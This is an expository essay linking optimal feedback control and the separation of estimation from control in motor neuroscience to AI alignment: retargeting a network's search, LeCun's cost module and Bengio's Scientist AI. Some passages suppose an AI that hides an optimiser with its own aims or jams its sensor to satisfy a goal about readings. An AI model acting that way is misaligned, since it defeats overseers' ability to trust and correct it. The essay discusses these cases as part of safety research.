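In *Interference between Flexible and Adaptive Reaching Control*, Doyen, Lefèvre and Crevecoeur (2025) had 20 people reach 20 cm forward to a target that was either 2.5 or 30 cm wide. The sideways variance of each person's end positions averaged 0.13 cm² for the narrow target and 1.70 cm² for the wide one. When a robot pushed the hand to the right during the reach, the averages were 0.15 and 5.65 cm². People corrected for the push when the target was narrow but let it carry them along the wide target.

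The minimal intervention principle doesn't hold everywhere. *Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables* studied how several fingers hold an object still, a task in which squeezing harder doesn't change the object's position. It found that such irrelevant variables were actively controlled too. *Constraints on neural redundancy* used a brain-computer interface, so the researchers knew exactly which patterns of activity in motor cortex would move a cursor identically. Minimal intervention did not accurately predict which of these equivalent patterns occurred.

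### A proposed map of the brain

*A computational neuroanatomy for motor control* (Shadmehr and Krakauer, 2008) assigns the parts of such a controller to brain regions. The last column gives the nearest equivalents in the LQG equations.

| Region | Proposed job | LQG equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| cerebellum | learn a forward model and predict what commands will do | $A$, $B$, $C$ |
| parietal cortex | combine predictions with sensory signals | $L$, $\hat x$ |
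| basal ganglia | learn costs and rewards, and estimate the cost still to come | $Q$, $R$, $P$ |
| premotor and primary motor cortex | turn the estimate into commands | $K$ |

Even under this mapping, the basal ganglia would represent more than the goal, because the cost-to-go also depends on the dynamics.

The best lesion evidence for the map comes from comparing two diseases. In 2005, Maurice Smith and Reza Shadmehr studied people with cerebellar degeneration and people with Huntington's disease, which mainly damages the basal ganglia, as they reached while a robot applied unfamiliar forces. The Huntington's patients learned to compensate for the forces about as well as healthy people, although earlier work had found that people with the disease were bad at correcting a movement already under way. The cerebellar patients could barely learn to compensate, but their corrections during a movement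 were largely intact.

The evidence for the other assignments is thinner. In 1998, Daniel Wolpert and colleagues described a patient with damage to the superior parietal lobe who lost track of a limb when it was out of sight, as if unable to store an estimate of its position. In 2007, Pietro Mazzoni and colleagues found that people with Parkinson's disease, which affects the basal ganglia, could move as fast and as accurately as healthy people but needed more attempts to do so. They interpreted this as a change in how the patients weighed effort rather than a loss of ability. Damage to motor cortex or its pathway to the spinal cord causes weakness and clumsiness, but it would do so wherever the brain computed motor commands, because the commands reach the spinal cord by this route.

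Shadmehr and Krakauer warn that the effects of lesions are hard to interpret, because a deficit that seems to come from the damaged part may come from the rest of the system compensating for the damage.

Van der Vliet, Frens and colleagues (2018), in *Individual Differences in Motor Noise and Adaptation Rate Are Optimally Related*, tested whether learning in healthy people is tuned as a Kalman filter would be. They showed 69 people a cursor that moved at an angle to their hand. A Kalman filter should adapt faster if the planned direction drifts, and more slowly if noise enters only when the movement is carried out. People differed in this way, with a correlation of 0.54 between the filter gain calculated from each person's noise and how fast that person adapted. This is evidence of something like an estimator, but the experiment did not vary the goal, so it couldn't show whether the estimator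 is independent of the goal.

### Goals affect feedback in many areas

If separate brain regions handled estimation and control, only some regions should respond differently when the goal changes. Omrani, Murnaghan and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Distributed task-specific processing of somatosensory feedback for voluntary motor control* by nudging monkeys' arms and recording from neurons in five areas of cortex. Activity that depended on the goal would suggest the control law, while the same response regardless of goal would suggest state estimation.

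They varied the goal in two ways. In one comparison, the monkey either had to return its hand to a target or could watch a film and ignore the nudge. In the other, it always had to reach a second target, but the nudge pushed its hand either into that target or away from it. The table shows when each area's average activity first responded to the nudge, and when it first differed between the two conditions of each comparison.

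| Area | First response (ms) | Respond or watch a film (ms) | Which target (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| primary somatosensory, areas 1 and 3 | 17 | 40 | about 150 |
| primary somatosensory, area 2 | 18 | 70 | none found |
| parietal area 5 | 21 | 23 | about 150 |
| primary motor | 22 | 38 | 66 |
| dorsal premotor | 25 | 42 | 98 |

The second comparison fits the proposed map quite well. Motor cortex distinguished between the targets at about 85 ms, before the muscles did, and the parietal areas did so only much later. The first comparison does not fit, because parietal area 5, a candidate for state estimation, was the first area to show whether the monkey had to respond, almost as soon as it registered the nudge. Omrani and colleagues suggest that this area links the estimate to the control law.

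However, a film takes the monkey's attention off its arm as well as changing how much a displaced hand matters. An estimator with limited capacity should track the arm less closely when the arm's position doesn't matter, so area 5 could still be part of an estimator that takes the goal into account. The differences in the somatosensory areas were small, and a second statistical method did not detect them.

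Patterns of activity within motor cortex don't settle the question either. During a reach, the combined activity of many neurons there tends to rotate through a regular loop, which many researchers had taken as a sign that motor cortex generates movements largely by itself. Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, trained a two-layer network as a whole to control a simulated arm with six muscles, without assigning either layer to estimation or control. Rotations appeared in both layers and in the delayed signals from the joints.

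The rotations appeared even in a version of the network without recurrent connections, whose units could not pass an estimate from one moment to the next. This version had less need for an estimate than most controllers do, because its inputs included the speeds of the joints. In monkeys, somatosensory cortex showed rotations too. Finding rotations in a brain area therefore doesn't show that the area contains the control law, or that the brain has a separate one.

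A network that strictly separates estimation from control can also move an arm. In *Neural optimal feedback control with local learning rules*, Friedrich, Golkar and colleagues used separate groups of model neurons to represent the state estimate, the prediction error and the command. Errors in predicting sensory signals train the estimator, and a cost signal, which dopamine might carry in a real brain, trains the control law. On simple linear tasks with delayed feedback, the network's cost was close to that of the best LQG controller.

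As with the modular navigation agents, the designers built this division in. But the model shows how learning could maintain such a division, because the cost signal never adjusts the estimator's connections. If the brain does use separate learning signals, they could help keep estimation and control apart in a way that end-to-end training does not.

### Noise that grows with the command

The separation theorem assumes that noise doesn't depend on the action, but in muscles it does. *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation Methods Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (Todorov, 2005) states that the standard deviation of a muscle's force grows in proportion to the force. Vision has a similar problem, since errors in judging an object's position grow with the object's distance from the centre of gaze.

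For the boat, noise in the thruster could take the form

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t + c\,u_t\,\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random with a variance of 1. The action no longer cancels out of the estimation error, because the crew knows what thrust it ordered but not what it got. Each gain now depends on the other. Strong thrust makes the prediction less reliable, so the filter should give the sonar more weight. Thrust also becomes riskier, so the crew should use less of it, and how much less depends on how soon the estimator will notice the resulting errors.

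Todorov's method alternates between the two gains, computing the best control law for a given filter, then the best filter for that control law. It allows only linear filters with gains fixed in advance, which keeps the problem solvable. In Todorov's simulations, the gains converged quickly and the restriction made almost no difference.

The table gives the best gains of this kind for the boat from the earlier examples, with all other quantities equal to 1. The noise is severe, with $c = 0.5$, so the typical error is half the thrust.

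| Change | $K$, ordinary noise | $L$, ordinary noise | $K$, thrust noise added | $L$, thrust noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.549 | 0.635 |
| distance costs four times as much | 0.828 | 0.618 | 0.691 | 0.642 |
| sonar errors have four times the variance | 0.618 | 0.390 | 0.537 | 0.405 |

Estimation and control are no longer independent, but the dependence is weak. Quadrupling the penalty on distance raises the filter gain by about 1%, and quadrupling the variance of the sonar errors lowers the control gain by about 2%. Either effect would be hard to measure in an experiment.

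*Dissociable Effects of Urgency and Evidence Accumulation during Reaching* came to a similar conclusion with a model of the human arm. When its simulations included noise that grew with the signals, movement speed still mainly affected the control gains, and the quality of vision still mainly affected the estimator. The separation theorem doesn't hold with this kind of noise, but the division between estimation and control may still be a good description.

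The coupling between estimation and control can be stronger when people can choose what they see. In *When Optimal Feedback Control Is Not Enough*, the visibility of a cursor depended on the state, so moving the cursor could also improve the next observation, which is another example of the dual effect.

### Changing the target and the forces in mid-reach

The experiment by Doyen and colleagues comes closest to testing the division between goal and dynamics in people. Changing the target's width changes the cost function. To change the dynamics, they used a *force field*, in which the robot pushed the hand to the right in proportion to the hand's forward speed. At half a metre per second, the push was 6.5 newtons.

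Of the 76 participants, the first 20 reached without the force field and another 20 with it. In both groups, once the hand had travelled 6 cm, the target could switch between narrow and wide, the robot could add a sudden, constant sideways push of 9 newtons, or both could happen together. The other 36 participants did control experiments, which combined the force field with only some of these events.

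The main comparison measured how far along the wide target the hand came to rest after a sudden push to the right. If the target had been wide from the start, the force field made no detectable difference (0.23 cm, $p = 0.58$). If the target switched from narrow to wide during the reach, people in the force field ended about 1.0 cm closer to its centre ($p = 0.002$), making corrections that the new target did not require. Their end positions also varied less than their positions earlier in the reach, which happens when a controller steers back toward a particular point. Consistent with this, muscle recordings showed that people relaxed their response to the push when the target widened, but less clearly in the force field than without it.

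So people in the force field could use a wide target, and the interference appeared only when the target changed during the movement. Doyen and colleagues conclude that adapting to forces and adjusting to a new goal depend on each other during a movement.

The force-field and comparison groups were also made up of different people, so some of the 1.0 cm could be a difference between the groups. This is less likely because the same two groups did not differ significantly when the target stayed wide. But Doyen and colleagues analysed the two conditions separately, and the 95% intervals for the group difference overlap slightly (−0.59 to 1.06 cm without a switch, and −1.67 to −0.37 cm with one). Finding a significant difference in only one condition is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the switch made the difference larger. The muscles were also more active in the force field before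 the push, which may have changed the response to it.

The control experiments tested the reverse effect, whether the target and the pushes influenced how people learned the force field. People who experienced both learned at a similar rate to people who had only the force field, but compensated for less of it in the end. The sudden pushes caused this difference. Changes in the target alone left the amount of adaptation about the same, though with only 12 people per control experiment, a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

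Doyen and colleagues describe the interference as asymmetric, and the LQG equations suggest a possible reason. The cost doesn't appear in the estimator, so a new target should not affect how well people learn the dynamics, and apparently it didn't. The dynamics do appear in the control gain, so a person in a force field who suddenly sees a wider target has a fraction of a second to find a gain that suits both the field and the target. When the target was wide from the start, there was time to prepare. The sudden pushes are extra forces rather than a change of goal, and they could make the force field harder to identify.

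On this reading, the experiment is not evidence against separating estimation from control. Doyen and colleagues offer other explanations, including a single cost function that governs both kinds of adjustment and a hierarchy that gives some adjustments priority.

### Is perception separate from action?

Cognitive scientists have long argued over whether perception and action are separate parts of the mind. In 1983, Jerry Fodor proposed that perception is a module, which beliefs and desires cannot influence. Susan Hurley later called the resulting picture, with thought between perception and action, the "classical sandwich". Supporters of embodied and enactive theories reject it, arguing that perception and action affect each other too quickly and continuously, through the body and the world, to count as separate parts.

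Baltieri and Buckley (2018), in *The modularity of action and perception revisited using control theory*, argue that the separation principle makes this dispute precise, with the estimator corresponding to perception and the control law to action. The principle also shows that constant feedback from the world is not enough to refute the sandwich, because an LQG controller receives such feedback and still divides into an estimator and a control law.

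Baltieri and Buckley then argue that organisms don't meet the conditions for separation. Bodies are nonlinear, biological noise need not be Gaussian, and nobody knows whether real costs are quadratic or whether brains can keep track of how noisy their signals are. (Non-Gaussian noise alone would not rule out separation, however.) They accept that a brain may be *approximately* separable when these conditions don't hold exactly. But separation also requires that the estimator receive a copy of every motor command, and they argue that this requirement can't be approximately met, because a copy is either there or not. Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain has one.

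They prefer *active inference*, a theory in which the brain predicts its sensory input and simple reflexes move the body until the input matches the prediction. One model then produces both the estimates and the movements, without a copy of the motor command.

The estimator's copy of a command doesn't have to be exact to be useful, so the all-or-nothing argument isn't convincing. If a crew orders a thrust that moves the boat 3 metres and the estimator's copy is 10% too small, the prediction is off by 30 centimetres, and later sonar readings will reduce the error. The estimation error now depends on the action, so the theorem no longer applies exactly, but the estimator still works. There is also anatomical support for such copies. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) describes branches of the pathway from cortex to spinal cord that are thought to carry copies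 of motor commands toward the cerebellum. But it also describes feedback control as distributed throughout the motor system, which doesn't support the idea that estimation and control each have a single module.

In *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) supported their case with a simulation of a block sliding without friction. An LQG controller brought the block to its target, but when an unmodeled outside force began to push the block, the controller's estimate of its position became wrong and the block drifted away. Their active inference controller coped with such forces, and they show that in linear models it does so by integral control, which uses the running sum of errors that held the boat against a current.

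The LQG controller failed because its model left out the force, not because it separated estimation from control. An engineer could add the force to the quantities it estimates, as in the boat controller, whose separate estimate of the current matched the running sum. An organism that can resist unexpected forces could therefore have either architecture.

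## What a missing division means for finding a network's goal

Anyone who wants to read or change a network's goal must assume something about how the network stores it. Some researchers expect capable agents to contain a goal that engineers could replace. Others expect modelling and planning to merge, and a third group would rather build in the division between goal and world model than rely on training to produce it.

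### A goal that engineers could swap

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth (2022) conjectures that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. This is a claim about the system's parts, unlike the theorems about competent agents, which concern the information an agent must have.

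In Wentworth's terms, a search process takes any of a broad range of goals and returns a plan for achieving it. The rest of the system interacts with the search only through that goal and plan. The world model is a separate part that takes in observations and answers queries from the search. The goal refers to something in the world model, such as the variable for the boat's position. Wentworth does not count proofs that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts, and dismisses the good regulator theorem for this reason.

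The word "robustly" excludes simple devices. In the comments, Thane Ruthenis imagines a thermostat that must keep a room at a constant temperature while a hostile civilisation tries to cool it. A fixed rule would eventually fail, because the thermostat would have to respond to attacks it had never encountered. This makes the conjecture plausible, but Wentworth had no proof.

If the conjecture is true, changing a goal could be simple. Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes to "retarget the search" in three steps:

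1. Find the network's internal concept for the desired goal, such as what the user intends.
2. Find the search process.
3. Set the search's input to that concept.

Engineers would then set the goal directly, so they would no longer have to worry about goal misgeneralisation. They would still have to choose the right goal, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that the network's concept of the target could be very fuzzy. And if the network later reorganises its world model, the goal may no longer refer to what the engineers meant.

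### Planning without a stored world model

Alex Flint's reply to Wentworth describes an agent that plans well without ever storing a world model. It starts with some plan and repeats three steps:

1. Draw several possible world models at random.
2. Score each one by how well it explains the observations.
3. Adjust the plan slightly to do better in each of these models, with larger adjustments for models that score higher.

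Suppose the boat is 2 metres east of the buoy and the crew has to plan a single push before a current carries the boat further east. Based on past readings, a current that moves the boat 1 metre scores three times as high as one that moves it 3 metres. If the aim is to minimize the squared distance from the buoy, the planned push settles at 3.5 metres west, which cancels the 2 metres and the average current of 1.5. The computer's memory never contains that average, because it holds only the plan and whichever models the program is trying out at that moment.

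Flint concludes that for every divided agent there is a tangled one that arrives at the same plan. Another commenter, Q Home, asked whether the agent must still model the world independently of its planning. This is a good objection, because the scoring step never uses the goal. An engineer with the program could change the goal in the third step and leave the second alone. The example shows that an agent needn't store a world model, but the procedure in the example still separates modelling from planning. Flint suspected that one could tangle the two further.

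Flint also notes that the tangled agent would generally need more computation, so the example doesn't show that efficient agents are tangled. Another of Flint's examples suggests the opposite. A computer sends out simple robots every day and makes more copies of the most successful ones. This system has no clear world model or planner. To speed it up, engineers train a model to predict how well each robot policy will do, then search for policies that are predicted to do well. The faster system has an obvious world model and search.

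A better argument from efficiency came up in the discussion of the retargeting proposal. No agent can consider every plan, so a search needs heuristics, quick rules for choosing which options to consider. The best heuristics may suit only one goal. The chess program Stockfish, for example, combines search with heuristics for winning. If its goal were instead to maximise the number of pawns it ever has, those heuristics would no longer help, and its table of solved endgames would be useless.

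The same could happen to a boat in a harbour with berths numbered from 0 to 10. The boat's original goal is its mooring at berth 0. The planner looks two berths ahead and uses a stored table of distances to the mooring for the rest of the route. An engineer changes the goal to berth 10 but forgets to update the table. From berth 8, the planner finds the new goal within two steps and takes the boat there. From berth 7, the new goal is out of range, so the planner relies on the table and takes the boat to berth 0. Someone who tested the edit only from berths 8 and 9 would think it had worked.

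Wentworth replied that an agent can generate heuristics for each new goal. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful guide to any destination. Wentworth also thinks that engineers with good enough tools could retarget an adult human's search, since people take on arbitrary tasks all the time, but concedes that most people mostly act out of habit. The critic expected such retargeting to fail. By the end of the exchange, the critic accepted that a network could contain a retargetable search, but still expected networks to depend more on skills tuned to their training.

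### Designs that keep the goal apart

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a design with six modules, including a world model and a module that computes the cost of predicted states. Part of the cost module, the *intrinsic cost*, is hard-wired, so training cannot change it. Another part, the *critic*, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Engineers would therefore know where the basic goal is. But the critic combines the goal with the dynamics, as any estimate of future cost does. A "configurator" also adjusts perception and the world model to the current task, so what the agent perceives would still depend on what it has to do.

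Even when a system has a separate place for its goal, engineers still have to work out what to put there. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that LeCun's design could lead to controllable AI only if someone solves a hard problem centred on the intrinsic cost.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but pursues no goal. One component generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By this standard, even a classifier has a preference if its training gives one class twice as much weight as another. A storm forecaster trained with double weight on storms would report a 40% chance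 of a storm when the evidence supported 25%, so an apparent prediction can also reflect a preference.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train such a system. The training data record most text as "someone claimed X" instead of "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain people's goals without adopting them. Training also uses a fixed dataset and never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. When the system has to act, separate code that people can inspect chooses the action and withholds answers whose predicted risk of harm is too high. On the boat, the predictor would estimate the chance that each thrust brings the boat to the buoy, and a short program would pick the thrust. The owner could change the goal by editing that program.

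A predictor's answers can still affect what happens. If it forecasts that the fuel dock will run out, crews may rush to fill up and make the forecast come true, but a forecast that the fuel will last could be just as accurate. Bengio and colleagues have the separate code choose between such forecasts.

They also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

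$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training has favoured some predictors over others. $C$ is the factor by which training could increase that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The argument that $R$ and $C$ are small is less rigorous than the bound. It holds that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which nothing in the training rewards. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an optimiser with its own aims could still form in the predictor's weights, but argue that it would either show up in the predictor's explanations or have to keep making coordinated errors. Taking the goal out of the training objective therefore makes a hidden goal less likely but doesn't rule one out.

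Critics doubt that the separation will work. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) interprets its theorems about filtering AI systems as evidence that separating intelligence from judgment cannot achieve alignment. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* expects the same kinds of alignment failure from Scientist AI as from agents. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that Bengio now believes the predictor can be turned into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, and that critics fear it will arrive too late to matter.

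### Does a predictive world model depend on goals?

Bengio's design assumes that a system can learn about the world without acquiring preferences about it. LawZero, the nonprofit where he is scientific director, holds that this is possible for understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope". The basic argument is that prediction error doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Two crews with different goals would learn the same thing if they trained the same kind of model on the same logbook.

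In practice, the crews would have different logbooks, because their goals affect where they go and what they try. Attention has a similar effect. Babies look at faces long before they have any practical need to, and so learn more about people than about most other things. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that a world model constantly mediates between perception and behaviour, and that the agent learns it in the context of its own drives. The paper rejects the view that the model is a passive oracle that a decision-maker consults.

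Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different systems. A goal cannot influence the model if the data are fixed and the model has spare capacity, but it influences what the model leaves out if an agent collects its own data or has to choose what to notice. Scientist AI is the first kind of system, but people still have to assemble its dataset. Bengio and colleagues list a neutral choice of data and prior assumptions among the conditions of their safety argument.

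### What happens without a division

The one-unit network that imitates two different crews shows what researchers would face if a network had no division between its goal and its world model. Its rule is $u_t = 0.105u_{t-1} - 0.323y_t$, where $u$ is thrust and $y$ is the sonar reading.

The unit's activity is the boat's thrust. Because it rises and falls with the boat's distance from the buoy, a probe for the goal would seem to succeed, and a researcher might label the activity "distance from the goal". If the researcher sets it to zero, the boat coasts for one step, then heads toward the buoy again after the next reading.

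Editing the weights can damage estimation. Suppose the owner now cares a quarter as much about distance. The first crew's control gain should then fall from 0.828 while its filter gain stays at 0.390, which requires changing both of the network's weights. An engineer who changed only the second weight, to −0.241, would make the network equivalent to a controller with a control gain of 0.854 and a filter gain of 0.282. The edit was meant to make the boat gentler, but the resulting controller pushes slightly harder for a given estimate and relies too little on its sonar.

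Some edits work even though the network never stored a target. If the engineer adds a constant 3.23 to the right-hand side of the rule, the boat settles 10 metres east of the buoy. This works because the boat handles the same way in both places, and it would not work if there were a reef between them.

A larger network may have no single place to edit, as Mini and colleagues suspected of their maze agent. If a network stored three copies of the boat's target and steered toward their average, moving one copy 30 metres would move the boat only 10 metres. If it steered toward the middle value instead, the edit would not move the boat, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the copy had no role.

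The agent can still have a goal even if no separate part of the network represents it. From 10 metres away, the one-unit network brings the boat to within 10 centimetres of the buoy in ten steps, and it does so again whenever a gust pushes the boat off. If the buoy were next to rocks, the boat would be in the same danger whether or not a separate part of the network represented the goal.

Steering alone is too loose a test, however. Commenters on Wentworth's conjecture pointed out that a black hole also brings distant things into a narrow range of states, and that a nuclear bomb reliably changes its surroundings. Adam Jermyn suggested requiring actions that are specific to the starting situation, which a bomb's are not. The one-unit network passes this test because it pushes west when the boat is to the east and east when the boat is to the west. It is still a very limited agent, since it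 cannot find a way around an obstacle.

### The form of a goal and what it refers to

If an agent can have a goal without a separate part that holds it, researchers need a way to describe the goal that doesn't depend on how the agent stores it. Abel and Ho borrow the distinction in linguistics between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. In reinforcement learning, they treat reward as the form of a goal and a preference ordering over policies as its meaning.

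Goals with different forms can have the same meaning. Suppose an owner rewards the boat for reaching the buoy, with a bonus of 1 for each metre it gets closer and a penalty of 1 for each metre it moves away. If later rewards count in full, the bonuses and penalties add up to 10 on any route to the buoy from 10 metres away, so they don't change which route is best. The two owners who counted the same position costs one step apart had goals that differed in this way. Without the penalty, the meaning would change, because the boat could collect bonuses forever by moving back and forth.

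Some preferences can't be expressed as a reward that depends only on the present situation. Abel and Ho report a theorem that, in any finite environment of the usual kind, some way of dividing policies into good and bad ones matches no such reward. For example, a boat passes two junctions and can go north or south at each. Its owner wants it to make the same choice both times but doesn't mind which. At the second junction, north must earn more than south if the boat went north at the first, and less if it went south, so no fixed reward there can work. A researcher who looked only for a reward of this form could miss such a preference.

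Understanding a network's goal also requires knowing what the goal is about. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* defines a world model as a decision problem without its reward, then adds a utility function that can refer to states of the environment, observations, the agent's internal states or its actions. A boat that stays at its buoy might have a goal about its position or about its sonar reading, which normally agree. If the boat learned how to jam the sonar so that it always read zero, it would have a reason to do so only if its goal was about the reading. An experiment in which the position and the reading disagree could show which kind of goal the network has, but finding where the network stores the goal would not.

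The same work describes pairs of agents that have different types of goal and make decisions differently but always act alike, so no behavioural test could tell them apart. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict what an agent will do, but someone who wants to edit its goal also needs to know the goal's form.

### Partly divided networks

Many networks probably lie between a clean division and none, and the best method depends on what they have merged.

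Some agents, such as the forward-backward agent, take the goal as an input and use one model for many goals. Intervention works well on these agents. Researchers can replace the activity that carries the goal with activity recorded under another goal. They should then check that the agent pursues the new goal and that its predictions about the effects of any given action stay the same.

The input may not contain the whole goal, though. If training penalised collisions on every trip, the agent would have learned to avoid them without any instruction in the input. Researchers can look for such standing preferences by making them conflict with the goal they give the agent, for instance by placing the berth behind a row of soft floats that the boat could safely push aside.

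In other agents, training has compiled the goal into control gains, so there is no separate goal to swap. A behavioural test can identify these agents. For the light boat with a fuel price of 2, the best gain is 0.5. If the boat takes on cargo that halves the effect of its thrust, the best gain rises to 0.59. An agent that plans from a goal and a model should switch to 0.59 once it has noticed the cargo, whereas an agent with a compiled gain would keep using 0.5. Engineers have to retrain the agent with a new cost function to change a compiled goal, and they need to know the boat's dynamics as well as the gain to read it.

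Goal-shaped perception is easy to overlook because an edit can seem to succeed. Abel and Ho give the example of a driver who knows a town's bike paths but leaves them out when planning a car journey. The simpler model ranks the driver's options the same way the full one would. If a network had learned only the simpler model and engineers retargeted it to plan for a cyclist, it would return a sensible route by road, and nobody might notice that a bike path would have been quicker.

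The engineers could expose this by closing the road and seeing whether the agent finds the path. They could also probe for bike paths before making the edit, although a failed probe would be weak evidence that the information was missing. If it is missing, changing the goal or the control law won't add it. The engineers would have to retrain the agent's perception too, on journeys where bike paths matter.
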